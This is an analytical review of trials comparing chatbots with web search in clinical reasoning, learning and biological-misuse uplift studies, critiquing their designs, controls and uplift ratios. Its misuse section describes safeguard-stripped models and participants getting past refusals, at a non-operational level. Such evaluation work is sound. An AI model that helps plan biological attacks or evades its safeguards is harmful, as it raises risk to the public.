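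*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half were also given GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 scored their reasoning and final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

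This result is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an 8-point difference, so they could easily have missed a 4-point one.

GPT-4 working alone outperformed the physicians, with a median score of 92%, so the cases left room for it to help them. Yet physicians who had access to it gained little. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians lacked skill in writing prompts, but the trial didn't test this. The model alone also had an advantage because the researchers had refined its instructions in advance. The gap prompted a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, which used a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate with the clinician.

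Adding GPT-4 helped more in a trial of treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. Both groups again had conventional resources, and one also had GPT-4. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The review warns against concluding that GPT-4 is better at management than at diagnosis, because the two trials also differed in cases and scoring.

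A trial on rare diseases found a much larger gain. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, a model trained on about 150,000 real and synthetic rare disease cases. Each physician had five cases from their own specialty to diagnose, and 76 physicians finished. Adding RaDaR raised diagnostic accuracy by 21.4 percentage points.

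The gain over search was about 2 points in one trial of diagnosis and 21 in another. The trials measured different outcomes, with Goh and colleagues scoring the whole chain of reasoning, and RaDaR is a newer and more specialised model than GPT-4. The choice of cases may also matter, because Goh and colleagues deliberately left out exceedingly rare diseases. A physician can look up a disease she already suspects, but searching for one she has never heard of is harder. If that explains the difference, the benefit of adding AI depends as much on how well search works for the task as on the quality of the model.

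The most recent of these trials suggests that physicians still don't get the full benefit of AI. An extended version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 in which 101 American physicians wrote management plans for real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician did two cases with search and reference works but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied, so practice and fatigue affected all three conditions about equally.

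Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI than with search and reference works alone, although Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The condition that allowed anything clearly tests AI as an add-on to search. The GPT-5.4 condition is harder to classify, because Wu and colleagues don't specify in their description of the method whether physicians could also search.

Many physicians barely used the AI. When they did use it, they exchanged an average of 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all of those suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's. The advantage of plans written with AI was larger when Wu and colleagues grouped plans by whether the physician had actually used it. But physicians chose whether to use it, so that comparison is no longer randomized.

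Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models working alone. Every model did better than inaction, but a physician with a search engine is a more demanding comparison.

All of these physicians wrote answers about written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used an electronic record system with or without an LLM. The control group practiced as usual with that system, so the trial didn't specifically compare the LLM with search. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the control group, and the difference was still not significant after adjustment. With so few failures, even a useful assistant had little room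 to lower the rate.

### Speed and accuracy

A chatbot can beat search by being faster, more accurate, or both. The table shows four trials in which speed and accuracy changed in different ways.

| Trial | Comparison | Score with AI, against control | Time with AI, against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Replacement | 95% against 92% on easy tasks, 47% against 93% on the hard one | 1.6 against 3.4 minutes per task |
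| Bergh and Vassar | Replacement | 89% against 69% | 16.4 against 24.1 minutes for three tasks |
| Goh and colleagues | Add-on | 76% against 74% | 519 against 565 seconds per case |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | Add-on | 6.5 points higher | About 119 seconds longer per case |

Only the programming students were clearly both faster and more accurate with AI, and those two results aren't fully independent. The students had a 30-minute limit and the Google group used 24 minutes on average, so some of that group probably lost points because they ran short of time. The groups took about equally long on the first program, but the difference grew as the tasks got harder. On the third, the Google group took 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT group took 5.9.

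These were short exercises for beginners. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers became slower when they added AI to their usual tools on software they knew well. The two trials differ in the people, the tasks, the AI tools and the type of comparison, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, neither measure differed clearly between groups. The estimated time saving was 82 seconds per case, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost.

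Physicians deciding on treatment scored higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case. Part of the gain could have come from the extra thinking time, which might also have helped physicians without GPT-4. Adjusting statistically for time wouldn't settle this, because the tool itself changes how long people take, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect being measured. Bergh and Vassar give this reason for not adjusting their own results. Researchers could instead fix the time per case in both groups, but the trial would then measure only how much AI helps within that limit.

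The trade-off was different in the SUV experiment, where LLM users took about half as long and were no less accurate on the easy tasks, but made many more mistakes on the hard one. Whether the tool is worth using therefore depends on how common hard tasks are. Suppose someone makes 100 such choices and one in five is hard, as in the experiment. If the tools are equally accurate on easy tasks, using the LLM causes about 9 extra mistakes and saves 180 minutes, or about 20 minutes per extra mistake. If only one choice in fifty is hard, it saves more than three hours per extra mistake. The researchers chose the one-in-five share to ensure that everyone met a hard case, so the experiment can't show how often LLM users would make mistakes in ordinary shopping.

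## Web search against chatbots in learning studies

Trials of finished work measure what people produce with a tool, while learning studies measure what people know or can do afterwards. A programmer on a deadline loses little if ChatGPT writes her code, as long as it works, but a student who hands in the same code may miss the practice the exercise was meant to provide. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for the programming students in Bergh and Vassar's trial.

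A search control has a different role in a learning study than in a work trial. Search users have to choose keywords, inspect results, open pages and compare sources, as *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes. Chatbots remove this work, which is a benefit in a work trial, but in a learning study the work may be how people learn.

### Giving both groups the same facts

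Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the friend some advice.

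In the experiments in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), people who learned from LLM summaries spent less time on research than those who used web search and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more similar across writers. Readers who didn't know which tool each writer had used found the LLM users' advice less informative and less helpful.

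The gardening experiment alone can't show why this happened, because Google may have led people to better information. Melumad and Yun therefore ran a version with 1,979 people in which everyone received the same facts. Participants typed a single query, which had no effect on what they saw. One group got the facts as a set of linked websites and the other as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary group still gained shallower knowledge.

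This design rules out better facts and better questions as explanations for the search group's results. The remaining explanation is the format and what it leads people to do, such as reading for longer or working out how two pages fit together. The format may also affect what people expect of themselves, since someone who sees a ready-made AI answer might conclude that the task needs little effort.

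Even when both groups are given the same facts, a person in the search group who opens only half of the links misses some of what the summary contains, which should put that group at a disadvantage. But Melumad and Yun describe only the *core* facts as identical, so the websites may have offered more examples and phrases to reuse.

Other experiments in the series controlled for other factors. In one on healthy living, both groups used Google, but one worked from ordinary search results and the other from Google's AI Overview, a summary written by the company's LLM. Differences in how people feel about Google and OpenAI therefore can't explain the result. Another experiment, with about 800 participants, tested a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four clicked on any link, and the LLM users'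 knowledge was again shallower.

The evidence is weaker on what participants knew. Melumad and Yun judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and computer analysis of the advice, rather than from a test of knowledge. A person can understand vegetable gardening well and still write only brief advice to an imaginary friend, especially when her pay doesn't depend on its quality. With samples this large, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the consistency of the results is little guide to the size of the loss.

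### Mental effort and reasoning

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports an earlier and much smaller experiment with a stricter measure of what people retained. In April and May 2023, 91 students at a German university researched whether a friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Google was used by 47 of them and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, by the other 44. After exactly 20 minutes of research, they all wrote a recommendation without access to web pages, chats or notes.

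Stadler and colleagues saw plausible reasons why students might learn more with either a chatbot or a search engine. A chatbot spares students from sorting through irrelevant pages, which could leave more attention for the subject. But it also spares them from drawing inferences and connecting ideas, so they might remember less.

Students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort of every kind than those who used Google. On a scale from 1 to 7, the effort of dealing with irrelevant or badly presented information averaged 3.0 with ChatGPT and 4.0 with Google. The effort of processing and connecting the content, which should help learning, averaged 3.1 with ChatGPT and 4.8 with Google. ChatGPT users also gave weaker justifications. Raters counted an average of 1.2 out of seven relevant points per student with ChatGPT and 1.9 with Google.

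Stadler and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the difference in useful effort fully explains the difference in justifications. In their analysis, effort accounted for 0.15 of the effect, and the remaining 0.19 did not depend on it. They call the explanation complete because the 0.19 was not statistically significant, but a sample of 91 can easily miss a real effect of that size. The study also didn't randomly assign effort, so students who worked harder may have differed in other ways.

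Missing information is another possible explanation. The seven points included specific facts, such as the risk of inhaling nanoparticles from a spray. If GPT-3.5's answers didn't mention sprays, its users were unlikely to mention them either, however hard they thought. The experiment with identical facts addresses this problem but lacks the closed-book writing task. A trial that combined identical facts with closed-book writing would be more informative than either experiment.

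### What an unaided group adds

Suppose that search users score 60 on a later test and chatbot users score 50. If a group that worked without any tool scores 60, search made no difference and the chatbot did harm. If that group scores 50, search helped and the chatbot made no difference. A trial with only the two tools can't tell these cases apart, but a teacher might discourage chatbots in the first case and just teach students to search in the second.

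*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of essay writers. One group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as a source. Another used Google without AI answers, and the third stayed offline, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. The 54 participants each wrote three essays while electroencephalography (EEG) caps recorded their brains' electrical activity.

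The unaided writers had the strongest and widest connections between brain regions, followed by search users and then ChatGPT users, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that prompts people to reflect on their AI use, reports that ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

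Search engine and chatbot users both showed weaker brain connections than the unaided group. Without that group for comparison, the measurements might suggest that search stimulates the brain. Weaker connections during a task don't necessarily mean less learning, because someone with a source in front of her doesn't have to write from memory. A calculator presumably reduces the brain activity that goes into long division, but only a later test without it would show whether the user had become worse at division.

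Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on* for a more conservative interpretation of the study's results. One reason for caution is the small sample of 54 people, an average of 18 per group. The caps monitored 32 regions, which form 496 possible pairs. With so many pairs and so few people, chance differences are likely unless the analysis corrects strictly for the number of comparisons.

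The claim of lasting harm has even less support. Kosmyna and colleagues say the reduced engagement they observed, which they call "cognitive debt," lingered when ChatGPT users later wrote unaided. Their evidence comes from a fourth session with only 18 people, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and former unaided writers were given ChatGPT. No search users switched, so the session can't show whether the aftereffect is specific to chatbots. People who had relied on Google for three essays might have had the same difficulty when they lost it.

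Tests of how well people recall their own essays also favour the unaided group almost by definition, because those writers had to come up with every sentence. They may have learned nothing new about the subject, since they consulted no source. An unaided group is a natural comparison when the aim is to practise a skill, such as writing or arithmetic. When the aim is to learn new facts, a third group with a textbook would be more useful, because people learn more facts from nearly any source than from none.

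The choice of control may also help explain why other studies have found better results for LLMs. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the intellectual habits needed to use LLMs well, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associate LLM use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. If most of the students in the control groups had ordinary lessons, a chatbot could teach students more than those lessons but less than an equal amount of searching.

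### Tests after a delay

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compared interactive and static ways of presenting information, tested participants after 24 hours because a night's sleep helps separate lasting memory from immediate recall. It had no search group, but its quiz included a useful safeguard for tests that people take at home. Two of the seven questions covered information that nobody had seen, and the correct answer was to say so. This discourages guessing and looking up answers, so in a trial with a search group it would also discourage those participants from consulting a chatbot during the test.

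*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) included a search condition and a much longer delay before the final test. In the study, 92 Korean university students studied astronomy, statistics and databases over three days. Each student used ChatGPT one day, Google another and digital textbooks without keyword search on the third. Every study period lasted 40 minutes. Students answered nine multiple-choice questions right afterwards and the same nine, in a different order, two weeks later.

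On the immediate test, students did worse with textbooks than with either ChatGPT or Google. Two weeks later, textbooks no longer differed significantly from Google, and the average gap between textbooks and ChatGPT had narrowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was less effective than books for retention. Students did forget less after using textbooks, but they had also learned less to begin with, so the narrower gap doesn't mean they ended up knowing more. ChatGPT and Google did not differ significantly on either test.

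Some features of the design may have hidden a difference between the two tools. Students had to write down each question, take notes and compose an answer whichever tool they used, so ChatGPT users did some of the organising they might normally have skipped. Everyone had also already answered these nine questions, and answering questions strengthens memory. A GPT model wrote the questions, which might have favoured students who had just read GPT's explanations.

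The newer trials with search groups have mostly tested learning immediately afterward. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* adds a hybrid condition, in which students can use AI to clarify a problem and then a search engine to check the answer, but its learning test is immediate. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 194 people, also tests learning immediately. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against before and after the research.

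Chatbot users added an average of 2.8 new arguments and search users added 2.6. Both groups scored about 2.8 out of 4 for reasoning. Based on the published standard errors, the chatbot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 fewer new arguments than search users to 0.8 more.

This tie is hard to interpret without an unaided group. People who spend five minutes thinking about school uniforms without a tool might also come up with two or three arguments they hadn't listed before. If so, the experiment measured time spent thinking more than what either tool taught. Yu and colleagues note that participants may have had little left to learn about familiar topics.

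### Unequal time on task

LLM users spent less time on research than search users in Melumad and Yun's experiments, but more in the experiment by Yu and colleagues (479 seconds compared with 329). People generally learn more when they study for longer, so a study's result can depend on whether participants choose when to stop. The invented scores below illustrate how much.

| Minutes of study | Facts remembered with a chatbot | Facts remembered with search |
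|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 | 12 | 14 |

Suppose chatbot users choose to stop after 10 minutes and learn 10 facts, while search users choose to stop after 25 minutes and learn 14. If everyone had to stop after 10 minutes, the chatbot users would learn 4 more facts than the search users. If everyone had to study for 25 minutes, the search users would learn 2 more than the chatbot users. So 2 of the 4 facts in the search users' original lead come from chatbot users stopping early.

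All of these comparisons are valid, but a teacher planning a 40-minute lesson needs the one with fixed study time, while a teacher setting homework needs the one where students stop when they feel finished. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software, in which study time on problems that AI can easily solve fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and students later did worse on supervised memory tests. The analysis compares periods rather than randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that many students don't spend the time they save on more study.

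Groups given the same fixed time may still study for different lengths of time. Stadler and colleagues suspect that some ChatGPT users finished well before the 20 minutes were up and then had to wait. If so, they studied for less time than the Google group and had more time to forget what they had read before writing. Researchers can check for this by logging what people do on the screen, as Yang and colleagues did. But dividing each score by the minutes of active study would be misleading, because people usually learn the most in the first minutes. In the table, chatbot users learn one fact per minute over 10 minutes but only about half a fact per minute over 25.

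A better approach is to randomize the time limit as well as the tool. With limits of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, for example, researchers could see how quickly people learn with each tool and where the gains level off. Another group for each tool could stop whenever they liked, which would show how much of the difference in learning between the tools in ordinary use comes from stopping early.

None of this measures what people do with the time they save. A student who learns 10 facts about sunscreen in 10 minutes and spends the next 15 on another subject may learn more overall than one who spends all 25 on sunscreen. Researchers could test this by giving participants several subjects and a single time limit, letting them divide the time as they like, and testing them on all the subjects a few weeks later.

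## Internet-only controls in studies of misuse

Trials that test whether a chatbot would help someone do serious harm, most often with a biological weapon, usually give the control group the internet and no language model. An attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine, so the chatbot adds risk only if it helps beyond what the search engine offers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) makes this comparison a design principle, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats the internet as the most easily accessible alternative to AI.

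An internet-only control guards against assuming that a chatbot's alarming answers would be hard to find elsewhere. Such answers show only that the model can provide dangerous information. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found such answers in their participants' chats and judged that they generally mirrored information already available online.

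Misuse studies with internet-only controls are add-on comparisons, since the AI group also has the internet. But participants often have access to fewer sources than an attacker would. Mouton and colleagues barred both groups from printed material, the dark web and sources in other languages. Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them, and blocked email and chat, so nobody could ask a human expert. A real attacker might own textbooks or know a biologist. A chatbot would probably add less for that person than such a trial suggests, because a biologist can give some of the same help.

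Public chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, so a trial of a public chatbot measures the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic gave participants a version of its model Claude with the safeguards removed, and Hong and colleagues used models without the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. These trials estimate how much a model could help someone who had got past its safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* left safeguards in place, but about 90% of the participants with LLMs gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

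### The first trials

Mouton and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, had teams of three play attackers in one of four invented scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an LLM from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility, and there was no statistically significant difference between the scores of plans written with and without an LLM.

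"The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks" (2024) concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what LLMs could then assist with. The result doesn't support so strong a claim. Only four teams were internet-only, and the researchers thought that differences in the teams' skills probably mattered much more than access to an LLM, so the study could have missed the effect of even a fairly useful model. Three extra teams with other backgrounds, such as people who knew LLMs well but not biology, all had an LLM. No internet-only team had a matching background, so the extra teams can't show how much an LLM helps people like them.

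OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams, which allowed a larger sample. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written research questions, and a random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders who didn't know which answers came from GPT-4 users scored accuracy out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and neither gain was statistically significant.

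Only the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. They seemed to get more out of the chatbot than the students did, but the difference could be due to the model, the people or chance.

GPT-4 users also wrote more complete answers, but again the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI points out that this may partly reflect what people write down rather than what they find. A language model produces long, detailed answers, while someone using a search engine may find the same details and leave them out.

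An average score can also hide the participants who matter most for risk, since a small improvement to a hopeless plan makes little difference. OpenAI therefore counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10. More participants reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but with about 25 people in each of the four groups, these differences weren't significant either.

The models in both trials are long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

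### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the practical work that written plans leave out. In their eight-week trial, novices attempted five tasks over 39 sessions, using materials chosen to be safe. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods themselves. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) managed with LLMs and 5 of 76 (6.6%) managed with the internet alone.

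The tasks were so hard that nearly everyone failed (a floor effect), and nine successes in total are too few to show much about whether LLMs help. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%.

At success rates this low, the trial could detect only a large difference between the groups. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, and one more success in the LLM group would have raised that ratio to 0.99. The LLM group would have needed 13 successes, or about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, to reach statistical significance on the trial's own test. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

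The other outcomes were more favourable to LLMs, with the LLM group succeeding more often on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 53 people succeeded with LLMs and 42 without (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059). The LLM group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and attendance could depend on how well the work was going.

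Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the LLM group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, though, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A good start by a few people can therefore put a group ahead at every later step.

Because so few people finished the whole sequence, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For the core sequence alone, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

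The ratio rises from 0.79 to 1.42 because the statistical model uses much more of the data. It includes the success of a participant who grew cells but failed at everything else, which is not reflected in the main outcome, so the pooled estimate is more informative. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval runs from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. The main result shows no significant difference, but that is not evidence that the AI models were safe.

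The gain may have been small partly because the internet group already had good help with the physical skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can show careful handling, which a chatbot mostly has to describe. The LLMs also made frequent errors on the task that depended most on exact technical details. On that task, people with LLMs first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate.

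### Large gains on written problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used models from about the same time and found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The study reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

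That figure appears to be an odds ratio. The study labels the interval as one, and its reported accuracies of about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them make people with LLMs roughly 3.5 times as accurate. Odds compare successes with failures rather than with all attempts, so they are 5 to 95 at 5% accuracy and 18 to 82 at 18%, which is 4.2 times as high.

The researchers also assigned participants less rigorously than in the laboratory trial. Forty-seven people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the long tasks, each randomly assigned to one condition. But ten people without such backgrounds answered all the shorter questions, using LLMs for one task and only the internet for the next, in alternation.

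Alternation compares each person with herself, which removes differences in ability, but it is predictable. Someone who knows that her next turn comes with an LLM could save a difficult question for it, if the rules let her choose. Participants in this study picked their tasks from a shared sheet and were supposed to work on whichever set had the fewest completed tasks, which limited their choice but may not have removed it. Flipping a coin after each participant had committed to a question would have prevented them from saving questions for the LLM. Neither alternation nor a coin flip prevents people from learning something with an LLM and using it in a later internet-only task, which would make the LLMs' advantage look smaller than it is.

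None of this seems likely to account for such a large effect. On a test of virology troubleshooting, scores were 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without. On a test about working with human pathogens, they were 41.3% with LLMs and 10.4% without. The small number of participants is a bigger concern. Having ten people answer many questions gives a fairly precise estimate of how those ten perform, but another ten might be much better at using a search engine.

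The study also reports that novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had no LLMs and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take at least 90 minutes. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore have come from the extra time.

LLMs gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the LLM group 53.4%. All participants had received the published paper the task was based on. The researchers suspect that this left participants with a reading exercise instead of a search for information. If they are right, much of the LLMs' benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right source, and giving the control group a good reading list would close part of the gap. This is still a hypothesis, because the task also differed from the others in format and participants, and its instructions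 were missing a section. A trial could test it by giving the key paper to a random half of each group.

The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratory trial. LLMs working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so a participant could do well on most of these tests by copying the model's answer, whereas in a laboratory she would still have to carry it out.

### Two small laboratory pilots

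In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the o1 group completed the three-day procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet-only group and four in the o1 group.

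Access to o1 therefore tripled the success rate or raised it by a third, depending on how many attempts are counted. A later chemical test confirmed the intended protein for two people in the internet group and three in the o1 group, a ratio of 1.5. Even the tripling could easily be due to chance. If o1 had made no difference to anyone, randomly dividing the ten people would still have put at least three of the four first-time successes in the o1 group about 26% of the time.

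Staff also stepped in when participants got stuck. This let everyone try more of the procedure, but it gave the internet group some of the expert help that an internet-only control is meant to exclude. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this help may have made the task look easier than it was.

Anthropic ran a similar pilot in 2024 that tested eight people on basic laboratory procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but everybody did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. This ceiling effect left little room for AI to improve the results.

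Anthropic took the control group's success as a hint that practical skill, which many people regard as the main barrier for untrained attackers, may be less of an obstacle than they think. Eight people doing easy procedures can't establish that. But a misuse study's control group does measure what people can already do without AI, which matters for risk whatever the uplift.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few or no control participants can complete. This avoids a ceiling effect but risks the floor effect that weakened the eight-week trial. The ideal task is nearly impossible without AI and quite possible with it, and researchers can't know in advance whether they have found one. More practically, they suggest splitting a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Each participant then supplies several results, including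 those who fail on the first day.

### How the control score limits a ratio

AI developers sometimes use uplift ratios, which divide the average score of people given a model by that of people given only the internet, to decide what safeguards the model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% and the group with the smaller Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. The ratios, calculated from unrounded scores, were 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

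Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. But no plan can score above 100%, so with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4, below the upper threshold. An alternative version of that threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75.

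The Opus 4 group could only just have reached the lower threshold, which required a score of 70%. The table shows how this depends on the control group. Its last column assumes that the model always adds 38 points, as it did in the trial.

| Control score | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Ratio if AI adds 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 4.8 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 42% | 3.5 |
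| 25% | 4 | 70% | 2.5 |
| 35% | 2.9 | 98% | 2.1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | Impossible | 1.95 |

If the control group had scored 40%, no model could have crossed even the lower threshold. The same model, adding the same 38 points, could be rated clearly acceptable or close to the upper threshold, depending on how well the control group searched the internet. An easier marking scheme or a control group that secretly used AI would lower the ratio.

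Chance also affects the ratio. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. With at most ten people in a group and scores reported as plus or minus 13 points, a difference of 2.5 points could easily come from who happened to be in the group. Anthropic judged the actual ratio of 2.53 too close to the threshold to rule out a serious risk, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

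If 25% and 63% were success rates, the odds ratio would be 5.1, about twice the ordinary ratio of 2.5. Unlike ordinary ratios, odds ratios aren't capped by the control group's success rate, but people often misread them as ordinary ratios, and the two differ most when success is common. A threshold of "five times" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which measure it applies to.

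The difference between success rates in percentage points is often closer to what matters for risk than their ratio. Suppose 100 people attempt something dangerous. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and there are two more successes. An increase from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2 but adds 30 successes. Estimating the added harm requires both success rates and the number of attempts, none of which can be worked out from the ratio alone.

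The scores in the Opus 4 trial are marks for a written plan, not success rates. Every plan contained at least one critical failure, including those written with Opus 4. A plan with 63% of the marks isn't 2.5 times as likely to work as one with 25%, and if a single critical error is enough to ruin an attack, both might fail.

Caps also affect how to read the pooled ratio of 1.42 from the laboratory trial. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8. The pooled ratio averages over easy tasks like this one and much harder ones, so an upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task doesn't rule out a larger ratio on a task that hardly anyone can do without AI.

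### Whether novices are the right people to test

A common objection to these trials is that they test the wrong people. Someone capable of a serious attack might have a biology degree, years of practice or a skilled team. Hong and colleagues suggest that such people may gain more from AI because they can spot wrong answers that a novice might miss, ask precise follow-up questions and fit suggestions into work they already understand. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

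One reply is that novices are the main concern. Many more people lack laboratory training than have it, so a tool that made up for that lack could greatly increase the number of potential attackers. Anthropic adopted its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with only a basic science background. An expert with the same model may be more dangerous than a novice with it, but the expert was already more dangerous without it, and only the change in danger is due to the model.

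There is little evidence on whether experienced biologists or novices gain more from LLMs. In OpenAI's trial, biologists and students used different versions of GPT-4, which confounds the comparison between them. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the benefit of LLMs for growing cells. If anything, the more experienced participants benefited less, but the estimate is very uncertain. Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so we can't draw conclusions about trained biologists from this analysis.

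The objection is more convincing when it concerns skill with AI. In the study of written problems, the models alone usually did better than the novices who used them, so a user who knew when to rely on the model could have scored higher without knowing any more biology. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. However, participants who used the LLMs more, or who uploaded more images, weren't significantly more successful. These comparisons aren't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

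Testing experts would also require a control group of experts, because the uplift for trained biologists is the difference between those with AI and those with only the internet. Comparing novices who have AI with experts who don't, as the study of written problems also did, shows whether AI can substitute for training, which is a useful but different estimand. OpenAI recruited both novices and experts and gave each their own internet-only group, which is the right design for comparing the two if everyone gets the same model.

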